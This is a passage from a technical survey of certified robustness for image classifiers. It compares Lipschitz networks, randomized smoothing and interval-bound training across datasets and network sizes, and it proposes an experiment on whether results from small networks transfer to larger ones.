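In their depth experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a plain convolutional network, an ordinary residual network and a LiResNet, all with the same loss and 256 channels. The plain network and the LiResNet can represent the same functions, and the same method bounds the Lipschitz constants of both. The table gives certified accuracies at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

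| Dataset | Blocks | Plain | Ordinary residual | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | Did not converge | 60.1% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 36.5% | 33.5% | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 35.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | Did not converge | 33.6% | 38.0% |

At 12 blocks, the LiResNet leads the plain network by 7.1 points on CIFAR-10. This lead must come from easier training, because neither a tighter bound nor a richer set of functions can explain it. At six blocks the lead is only 1.5 points, which suggests that skip connections matter little in shallow networks.

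The ordinary residual network's performance hardly changes with depth but is worse than the LiResNet's at every depth. Each of its blocks has two convolutions with a MinMax between them, so its six-block version has as many block convolutions as the other networks' 12-block versions. Its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also lower, about 74% compared with 80% or more for the LiResNet, as expected if a loose bound forces training to restrict the network more than necessary.

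Even the LiResNet gains little from more depth. Going from six blocks to 36 raised its certified accuracy by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100. On TinyImageNet, certified accuracy peaked at 24 blocks. Increasing the width from 64 to 512 channels with 12 blocks added about two points on each of the three datasets.

A LiResNet also reached a certified accuracy of 35.0% on full-size ImageNet at 36/255, with a standard accuracy of 45.6%. Hu and colleagues describe this as the first deterministic result on that dataset, and they could certify all 50,000 validation images in under a minute. The first layer divides each 224×224 image into 14×14-pixel patches, so the blocks work on a 16×16 grid, the same size as for CIFAR-10. This keeps the computation manageable but discards fine detail early. At a radius of 1, increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,000 lowered standard and certified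 accuracy by about 30%, compared with about 10% for the standard accuracy of an ordinarily trained network.

### Dense layers and generated data

Lipschitz networks tend to underfit, meaning they fit even their training images poorly. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) suspected that stacking more blocks helps little because small errors in each layer's bound multiply. They instead added eight dense layers of 2,048 neurons near the end of a 12-block LiResNet. These layers also have linear skip connections, so each adds the identity matrix to its weight matrix and then makes the sum orthogonal.

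They also trained on images generated by a diffusion model. This model learned only from the original training set, but a separate classifier, pretrained on 940 million other images, removed the 20% of generated images that matched their labels least well.

Their own breakdown for CIFAR-10 credits the new layers with 5.6 points and better use of generated images with 2.5. This understates the effect of the data, because the baseline already used generated images. Results from both LiResNet studies, again at 36/255, allow a better separation:

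| Dataset | Network | Original images only | With generated images | With improved generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 66.9% | 70.1% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet with dense layers | 69.2% | 75.6% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | 38.3% | 41.5% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet with dense layers | 39.0% | 46.5% | 50.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the dense layers add 2.3 points without generated images and 5.5 with them. On CIFAR-100, they add 0.7 and 5.0. The larger network therefore helps much more when there is more training data. For the network with dense layers, the best generated data adds 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 on CIFAR-100, far more than the layers add. These figures are estimates because other training settings may have differed between the two studies.

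Generated images can't fully replace the originals. Training on generated images alone gave 75.4% on CIFAR-10, while training on three generated images for every original gave 78.1%. Hu and colleagues think generated images help because they are easier to classify on average, so a network with a tight Lipschitz limit uses less of its capacity on unusual images.

On ImageNet, the dense layers and two million generated images together raised certified accuracy from 35.0% to 38.3%.

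### BRONet and LipNeXt

Bo-Han Lai and colleagues introduced BRONet in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). Its layers compute x − 2Px, where P projects x onto a learned subspace. This is a reflection, so it preserves lengths and has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. It also has the form of a linear residual block, with skip connection x and branch −2Px. Adding their Lipschitz constants, 1 and 2, would give a bound of 3.

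BRONet, trained with generated images, reached 78.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255. Six other methods of controlling the Lipschitz constant in comparable networks reached between 76.4% and 78.2%, so the choice of method matters less than the training data.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled Lipschitz networks to two billion weights. A LipNeXt block works as follows:

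1. Add a learned number to each position in the image grid.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift a quarter of the channels by one position, a sixteenth in each of four directions.
4. Undo the first mixing with the transpose of R, mix the channels with a second orthogonal matrix, and add a bias.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

The shifts replace convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all lengths only if its filter has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter does nothing but shift the image and possibly flip its sign. (The proof assumes that values shifted past one edge reappear at the opposite edge.)

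LipNeXt's blocks are not residual. They follow LiResNet's overall layout, but the published code never adds a block's input to its output. The network can probably do without skip connections, which help prevent vanishing gradients, because every step preserves the gradient's length. Orthogonal matrices and shifts don't change that length, and an absolute value only changes the signs of some of the gradient's entries.

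An ordinary training step would make the matrices lose their orthogonality. LipNeXt instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation, which it approximates with the first few terms of a series. At the end of every epoch, it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors.

These CIFAR-10 results at 36/255 help to separate the effects of architecture, size and data:

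| Network | Weights | Generated images | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet with dense layers | 83 million | No | 81.0% | 69.8% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% |
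| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |

At similar size and with the same data, LipNeXt is only 0.6 points ahead of BRONet. Making it four times as large adds 2.0 points, generated images add another 6.0, and then doubling its size again adds 2.5. Without generated images, certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 falls from 45.9% to 43.3% with the larger LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues found that even larger networks lost certified accuracy without extra data, which they attribute to overfitting.

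The ImageNet results separate the effects of architecture and size less clearly. At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt reached 40.3% certified accuracy with one billion weights and 41.2% with two billion, both without generated images. BRONet, with only 86 million weights, reached 37.6% without generated images and 40.7% with them. The largest LipNeXt is half a point ahead of the BRONet trained with generated images, which has less than a twentieth as many weights. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt's 22.4% is well above LiResNet's 14.2%, but that LiResNet was far smaller.

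Hu and colleagues tested depth and width separately on 400 ImageNet classes, at a radius of 1:

| Blocks | Channels | Weights (approximate) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 64 million | 22.9% |
| 32 | 2,048 | 256 million | 26.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 1 billion | 30.0% |
| 8 | 2,048 | 64 million | 22.4% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 128 million | 24.7% |
| 64 | 2,048 | 512 million | 26.9% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 1 billion | 26.8% |

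Certified accuracy rises with each increase in width but levels off with depth at about 64 blocks. A separate comparison of networks with one billion weights gave certified accuracies between 28.6% and 30.0%, with the best result at 32 blocks. However, the same network, with 128 blocks and 2,048 channels, reached 28.9% in that comparison and 26.8% in the first. This difference is larger than the range among the billion-weight networks, so the best depth remains uncertain, though the benefit of width is much clearer.

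Training the billion-weight LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes per epoch on eight graphics cards, compared with 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. LipNeXt can use low-precision numbers, while BRONet needs complex-number arithmetic for its Fourier transforms.

### Objections to the Lipschitz results

Low-precision arithmetic speeds up training but can weaken the guarantee, because the theorems assume exact numbers and a computer rounds its results. Brau and colleagues point out that the validity of LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout its pipeline.

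Another problem with the power method, which LiResNet uses, is that it approaches a layer's Lipschitz constant from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small. Because the certificate divides by this value, an estimate 5% too low makes the radius about 5% too large. Methods that approach the constant from above would avoid this.

The certification program itself can also have flaws. Brau and colleagues describe work by other researchers who formally verified a certifier for networks of this kind and found serious errors in the reference code for GloRo, the training method behind LiResNet. In one demonstration, the GloRo code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that radius. This doesn't show that the published LiResNet figures are wrong, but researchers should recheck them with a sound certifier.

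Generated data may not keep producing such large gains. According to results cited in the survey, each additional gain of about five points in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 requires doubling the training set.

Transformers are harder to certify with Lipschitz bounds. Their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, because the input determines both the values they combine and the weights for combining them. Variants with a finite constant exist, but the survey reports no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

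### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing doesn't bound the layers of a network at all. It builds a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs an ordinary network on each noisy copy, and returns the class with the most votes. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the leading class has probability p > ½ under noise, the new classifier's answer can't change within an ℓ2 radius of

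σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.90 certifies a radius of 0.64, and a probability of 0.99 certifies 1.16.

Randomized smoothing also gives a Lipschitz certificate. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹ of the probability for any class has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. This bound comes from averaging over nearby images with noise, so it doesn't depend on the network's weights, depth or skip connections, although these do affect how often the network recognizes noisy images.

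Researchers could therefore use ordinary residual networks from the start. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen and colleagues used a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet and a 110-layer one for CIFAR-10. They certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 127/255, four years before LiResNet.

A program has to estimate p from samples. The usual setting is 100,000 noisy copies per image, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take five billion passes through the network, so studies typically test only about 500.

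If all the votes agree, cutting the permitted chance of error from 0.1% to 0.0001% only doubles the number of samples needed for the same radius. The LiResNet study describes this growth as exponential, which is too pessimistic. Larger radii are harder to certify. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, and adding noise to raise that limit makes the images harder to recognize.

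Hu and colleagues compared their LiResNet with dense layers with smoothing methods on CIFAR-10. These are three of the rows:

| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original randomized smoothing (2019) | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model that removes noise (2022) | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| LiResNet with dense layers | 69.5% | 52.2% | 41.7% | 35.1% |

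The later smoothing method leads by about ten points at the small radii but is almost level with the LiResNet at a radius of 1. Its guarantee is probabilistic, while the LiResNet's is deterministic.

### Why smoothing is weak for ℓ∞

Changing each of d pixel values by ε produces a change of Euclidean length ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d. For a full-size ImageNet image, √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 127/255 guarantees robustness only to changes of up to a third of one brightness step in each pixel value.

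Other kinds of noise don't solve this problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise that certifies an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every possible base classifier needs a standard deviation of order ε√d in almost every pixel. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ε√d is 1.74, while pixel values only range from 0 to 1. This figure is approximate because the theorem leaves a constant open, but the required noise still grows with the size of the image, and in a large enough image it hides the content.

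Two other papers from the same year prove similar limits. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that Gaussian noise is close to the best choice in how its certificates depend on image size. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves a comparable limit for every method that uses only the probability of the correct class under noise. Methods that collect more information about the base classifier might do better, and *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) studies this possibility in theory.

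### Comparing ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results

Certified accuracies for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ aren't directly comparable because they measure robustness to different sets of perturbations. Converting a result from one norm to the other gives only a lower bound, which may be far below the true value.

For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.65/255. Conversely, an ℓ∞ certificate of 2/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255, because an ℓ2 attacker could put the whole change into one pixel. Comparing LipNeXt's 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 with CNN7's 63% to 66% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 therefore can't establish which network is better.

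The guaranteed minimum is more informative at larger ℓ2 radii. The largest CIFAR-10 LipNeXt certified 55.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, which guarantees at least 55.8% at an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255. That is clearly below CNN7, even though LipNeXt has about 30 times as many weights and was trained with the generated images. The comparison is unfair to LipNeXt, which was trained for ℓ2, but it shows that a very large ℓ2 network doesn't automatically give good ℓ∞ certificates.

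Randomized smoothing does better here. Its certified accuracy of 65.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees at least the same accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255, which is about as good as the best CNN7 results at 2/255. The theoretical limits on smoothing don't rule this out, because CIFAR-10 images are small. Covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 in the same way would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and none of the methods in the comparison certified more than 40% even at an ℓ2 radius of 1. Networks trained with interval bounds certify about 35% at 8/255, so their advantage probably lies at the larger ℓ∞ radii.

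### Network size and the kind of certificate

Certification doesn't inherently favour small networks. Randomized smoothing has worked with networks of 50 and 110 layers since 2019, but this is weak evidence about certified training with bounds, because smoothing never passes bounds through the layers. LiResNet and LipNeXt are more relevant, since errors in their layer bounds would multiply with depth as they do in IBP. They can use dozens of blocks because each linear layer has a tight bound and orthogonal layers keep the product of these bounds tight. IBP has no equally flexible family of layers whose bounds stay exact at any depth.

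The evidence for skip connections is narrower than the evidence for size. They clearly helped the 12-block LiResNet, but LipNeXt reached 128 blocks without them. They seem most useful when the layers don't already preserve the gradient's norm, and CNN7's layers don't preserve it.

LiResNet's linear branch would also work with IBP. Merging the branch with the skip connection before computing bounds would avoid the looseness that IBP otherwise adds where they meet. The IBP comparisons of 2020 and 2021 used ordinary residual blocks, which can't be merged this way because the branch contains a ReLU. Merging a single block would probably tighten the bounds only slightly, but the plain and LiResNet results at 12 blocks suggest that easier training could matter more.

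## Whether results on small networks transfer

Most of what researchers know about the newer interval methods comes from CNN7 and may not hold for other networks. The effects of a larger network, harder images and a different measure of robustness each need separate evidence. A training method could still beat its rivals on a larger network, but by a much smaller margin. It could also keep its lead on CIFAR-10 but lose it on harder images, or when researchers measure robustness with attacks rather than proofs.

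### The order of training methods

Shi and colleagues trained CNN7, a Wide-ResNet and a ResNeXt with each of three methods: plain IBP, CROWN-IBP and their own improved IBP. On CIFAR-10, improved IBP performed best and CROWN-IBP worst on every network, after both 70 and 160 epochs.

Improved IBP also came first in every comparison on MNIST and TinyImageNet, but the order of plain IBP and CROWN-IBP varied. On MNIST the two performed almost equally. On TinyImageNet, changing the warm-up from 10 to 20 epochs reversed their order on all three networks. CROWN-IBP beat plain IBP only on CNN7 with 10 epochs, and only on the two residual networks with 20.

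Longer training also changes how the methods rank. When Xu and colleagues trained for up to 2,000 epochs, CROWN-IBP beat IBP on all four of their architectures. Shi and colleagues observed that CROWN-IBP tends to need more epochs than their short schedules allowed. For these two methods, the training schedule seems to matter more than the network.

The size of the gain from improved IBP also transferred well. The table shows the reduction in verified error relative to plain IBP, in percentage points, calculated from the published averages or, for TinyImageNet, from single runs.

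| Dataset and schedule | CNN7 | Wide-ResNet | ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 70 epochs | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.93 |
| CIFAR-10, 70 epochs | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, 160 epochs | 1.43 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| TinyImageNet, 10 epochs of warm-up | 0.47 | 0.51 | 1.38 |
| TinyImageNet, 20 epochs of warm-up | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1.32 |

The gains on CNN7 and the Wide-ResNet differ by at most 0.17 points, although Shi and colleagues tested different penalty weights only on CNN7. The gains on the ResNeXt vary more.

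This is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence about SABR or MTL-IBP. All three methods in the comparison finish training on pure IBP bounds at the full radius and use the same bounds for certification. SABR and MTL-IBP leave the bounds much looser at small radii and rely on branch and bound for certification. The certified accuracies below, from the CTBench benchmark of Mao and colleagues, show how much this matters for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

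| Training method | Certified with IBP | Certified with CROWN-IBP | Certified with a complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

MTL-IBP ranks last under IBP bounds but first under the complete verifier. If the complete verifier leaves more images unfinished on a larger network, MTL-IBP's lead could therefore shrink even if the larger network is just as robust. The choice between good complete verifiers matters much less. Two that Mao and colleagues compared disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images at this radius.

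### Newer losses on an 18-layer residual network

*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how the newer losses behave on a residual network. It uses PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network that applies batch normalization and ReLU before each convolution instead of after.

The main difficulty was the size of the IBP loss before training. At a radius of 24/255 on CIFAR-10, it averaged about 11,000 for CNN5, 870,000 for CNN7 and 2.2 × 10¹⁶ for PreActResNet18. MTL-IBP adds the IBP loss, weighted by α, to the loss on attacked images. With α = 0.02, the IBP term would start at about 4 × 10¹⁴ on PreActResNet18, so the loss on attacked images would have practically no influence.

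Exp-IBP multiplies the two losses instead:

(loss at the attacked image)^(1−α) × (IBP loss)^α

With α = 0.02, the second factor is (2.2 × 10¹⁶)^0.02, or about 2.1. The IBP loss still influences training, but it no longer overwhelms the other part.

On CNN7, several losses that mix attacks and IBP perform about equally well after tuning, but this was not true on PreActResNet18. When De Palma and colleagues tuned each loss there to maximize the accuracy that IBP could certify on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Exp-IBP reached almost 20%, while MTL-IBP, SABR and a similar loss called CC-IBP were near zero.

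The network may not be the only cause. The training schedule had just 30 epochs and did not clip gradient norms, as certified training usually does. De Palma and colleagues consider the lack of clipping a major reason why pure IBP training was unstable here. With a schedule designed for IBP, Mirman and colleagues had reached 22.3% certified accuracy with an ordinary ResNet-18. Even so, the result is a clear reason not to assume that losses that are interchangeable on CNN7 will remain so on deeper networks.

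### How much of a published gain survives equal tuning

Judging whether a gain carries over to another network requires knowing how large it was on the original one. CTBench (Mao et al., 2025) found that many papers had compared well-tuned new methods with poorly tuned old ones.

CTBench runs six certified training methods and two adversarial ones in the same code. On each benchmark, it trains CNN7 with every method for the same number of epochs and with the same optimizer. On CIFAR-10, training lasts 160 epochs at 2/255 and 240 at 8/255. A complete verifier has up to 1,000 seconds for each image that faster bounds can't certify. CTBench tunes the penalty on large weights, the balance between ordinary and robust loss, and each method's own parameters, such as the size of SABR's box.

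Mao and colleagues also corrected two faults in how earlier code handled batch normalization. One made the statistics depend on small parts of a batch when the whole batch didn't fit into memory. The other changed the statistics between the attack and the loss calculation, so they used slightly different networks.

The table below shows MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy, in percentage points, calculated by subtracting the published figures. The main CTBench results use one fixed random seed, and the last column uses averages over three seeds.

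| Dataset and radius | Earlier papers | CTBench | CTBench, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 | 8.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 | 7.62 |

The large leads on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet mostly remain, but the small leads nearly disappear. However, MTL-IBP still has higher standard accuracy than IBP at 8/255 (54.28% compared with 48.51%).

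For IBP on MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues partly separated the effect of the code from that of tuning. An earlier paper had reported a certified accuracy of 93.10%. CTBench obtained 93.18% with the same settings and 93.80% after tuning. The 0.62-point gain from tuning IBP was larger than the lead reported for the newer method.

An architecture comparison can be unreliable if researchers carefully tune only one network. In the 2021 study, the gap between CNN7 and the Wide-ResNet after 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 was 0.33 points. For IBP at 2/255, the changes in CTBench improved a single network's result by 3.1 points. A few more tuning trials on the Wide-ResNet could easily have closed the 0.33-point gap.

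CTBench also tested a second network, CNN5, with settings tuned for CNN7. IBP came first and MTL-IBP last. Running the same settings in the code published with MTL-IBP reversed the order and put MTL-IBP first, with 91.45%. A separate count of uncertified images in the CTBench paper also puts MTL-IBP first, with 746, compared with 771 for IBP and 793 for SABR. These results can't settle whether the order on CNN7 holds even for a slightly smaller plain network.

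### Harder images

The ranking of methods changes between CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which has 20 times as many classes, even though the network is nearly the same. In CTBench, CROWN-IBP is 2.7 points behind IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but 2.3 points ahead on TinyImageNet. MTL-IBP leads the next-best method, STAPS, by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On TinyImageNet it leads by 5.4 points, with a certified accuracy of 27.73%. The usual perturbation radii also differ between the datasets, so the number of classes may not explain all of the change.

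More recent TinyImageNet results are close to that figure. The CNN7 networks in Ladner and colleagues' 2026 paper reached about 28%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, from the same year, uses TinyImageNet as its hardest dataset too.

Few interval methods have been tested on the reduced ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy at 1/255 rose from about 6% in 2018 to about 9% in 2020 and 13% in 2023, apparently the latest interval-based result. Interval methods are therefore still far from useful accuracy on this dataset.

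Some findings about how training works don't carry over between datasets either. Mao and colleagues counted the neurons active on unaltered images. On MNIST, MTL-IBP and TAPS (which uses IBP for the early layers and an attack for the later ones) kept more neurons active at a radius of 0.3 than at 0.1, while IBP did not. Mao and colleagues suggested that this ability to adapt helps explain why the newer methods perform better at large radii. But on CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods kept more neurons active at the larger radius.

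### Certified training as a defence against attacks

A network can withstand attacks without being certifiable, so some researchers use certified training only to improve accuracy under attack. De Palma and colleagues studied whether certified training can fix a failure of low-compute adversarial training.

The cheapest common attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

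FGSM shifts every pixel value by ε in whichever direction appears to raise the loss. Training on these images sometimes fails suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. The network still withstands FGSM, but its accuracy under an attack with several steps drops to almost zero. This failure is closely linked to how strongly the loss curves around an image, because a single straight step misses the worst points when the curvature is strong. Adding an IBP loss could help by limiting how much the outputs can vary within the permitted region.

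De Palma and colleagues tested MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and their own penalty, ForwAbs, which requires less computation. ForwAbs multiplies the input widths by the absolute weights of every layer, ignores the ReLUs, and penalizes the total width at the output. It needs only one extra pass through the network.

On CIFAR-10, FGSM training of PreActResNet18 failed about halfway through at 8/255 and within three epochs at 24/255. All three additions prevented the failure at both radii. The other experiments used N-FGSM, which adds random noise before the step and usually fails only at larger radii. The results varied between datasets:

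- On CIFAR-10, all three additions prevented the failure at 20/255 and 24/255. At 24/255 they also gave higher accuracy under attack than training with PGD-5, a five-step attack.
- On CIFAR-100, they prevented the failure at the same radii but greatly reduced accuracy under attack at smaller ones. De Palma and colleagues had tuned the settings only at 24/255.
- On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, N-FGSM did not fail at all. Adding MTL-IBP caused a failure at 12/255, which De Palma and colleagues attribute to how sensitive its loss is on deep networks.

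They then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment on CNN7 and CNN5 with the same short schedule, tuning Exp-IBP and ForwAbs separately for each network. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at 24/255, averaged over five runs.

| Network | Exp-IBP | ForwAbs | PGD-5 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 | 13.67% | 12.92% | 12.39% | 15.83% |
| CNN7 | 14.50% | 14.98% | 13.29% | 16.03% |
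| CNN5 | 15.26% | 14.36% | 12.94% | 15.28% |

PGD-10, adversarial training with a ten-step attack, leads Exp-IBP by 2.2 points on PreActResNet18 and 1.5 on CNN7, but the two are level on CNN5. Certified training therefore looks best relative to adversarial training on the smallest network. The smaller networks also start with much narrower bounds, so tightening the bounds probably restricts them less. All these classifiers are still weak, given that labeling every image the same would score 10%.

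A longer schedule helped pure IBP on CNN7. After 160 epochs, its accuracy under attack at 24/255 was 16.73%, compared with 15.14% for PGD-10. IBP did not have this lead on CIFAR-100, where it reached 3.78% and PGD-10 reached 6.15%, or at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where PGD-10 led by more than ten points.

Weak adversarial baselines can also make certified training look better than it is. In CTBench, CNN7 trained with SABR reached 36.11% accuracy under attack at 8/255, slightly more than the 35.93% for PGD training. De Palma and colleagues reached 37.76% on the same architecture with N-FGSM and 40.14% with PGD-10. CTBench reports 42.48% for EDAC, a stronger adversarial method.

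The leading adversarially trained networks are residual, and they are much larger and far more accurate under attack than the small convolutional networks. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Zekai Wang and colleagues reported about 67% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a WideResNet-28-10 with about 36 million weights, and about 71% for a WideResNet-70-16 with about 267 million. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% in 2024 with a WideResNet-94-16. Newer networks may be more accurate.

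These networks were about 25 to 30 percentage points ahead of the best CNN7 results above. Generated training images account for part of this lead, so architecture alone doesn't explain it. Still, a certified method that beats PGD on CNN7 has not beaten the best adversarial training. The larger networks have no comparable certificates. Even for adversarially trained CNN7 networks, the verifier in CTBench certified none of the first ten images within its time limit.

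### An experiment that would test transfer

PreActResNet18 differs from CNN7 in depth and width as well as in its skip connections, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. CNN7 itself offers a convenient starting point for a cleaner test. Its fourth and fifth convolutions both have 128 input and output channels on a 16×16 grid, so a skip connection around the pair needs no weights. One could run the test on CIFAR-10 as follows:

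1. Add three or six further pairs of such convolutions to get networks with 13 and 19 layers.
2. Train every depth, including the original seven layers, with and without a skip connection around each pair. Both versions then have exactly the same numbers of weights and neurons.
3. Train each network with IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP at 2/255 and 8/255.
4. Give every combination of network and method the same number of tuning trials on held-out training images. The trials should include the learning rate, warm-up and initialization, because the usual values come from CNN7.
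5. Certify all networks with the same complete verifier and time limit, and report the unfinished images and the accuracy under AutoAttack.

The networks of different depths would also have fairly similar numbers of weights. Each extra pair of layers adds about 295,000, so even the 19-layer network would have only about 10% more than CNN7. But it would have 2.7 times as many hidden neurons, which would make it harder to verify.

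The number of random seeds needed depends on the size of the effect and how much results vary between runs. In CTBench, the standard deviation of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is mostly between 0.2 and 0.7 points. If it is 0.3, detecting a half-point difference between two networks 80% of the time takes about six runs of each network at the 5% significance level. If it is 0.6, it takes about 23 runs of each. Testing whether one method's lead over another changes between networks takes twice as many runs of each combination of method and network, because four averages contribute to the uncertainty instead of two.

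Verification would probably take most of the computing time. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, Mao and colleagues needed about 10 hours to train one CNN7 and 75 hours to certify it on a single graphics card. Certifying 1,000 test images instead of 10,000 would reduce the certification time to about 7.5 hours. But if two networks differ on 10% of the images, the smaller sample alone gives their difference a standard error of about one percentage point. A sample of that size could reveal large effects, such as a method failing altogether, but not half-point differences.

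If the methods rank in the same order with and without skip connections, researchers can reasonably keep developing new losses on CNN7. If MTL-IBP falls behind Exp-IBP as depth increases, the size of the initial bounds is a likely reason. Researchers could then measure the IBP loss before training to predict, with little compute, which CNN7 results will carry over to a larger network.
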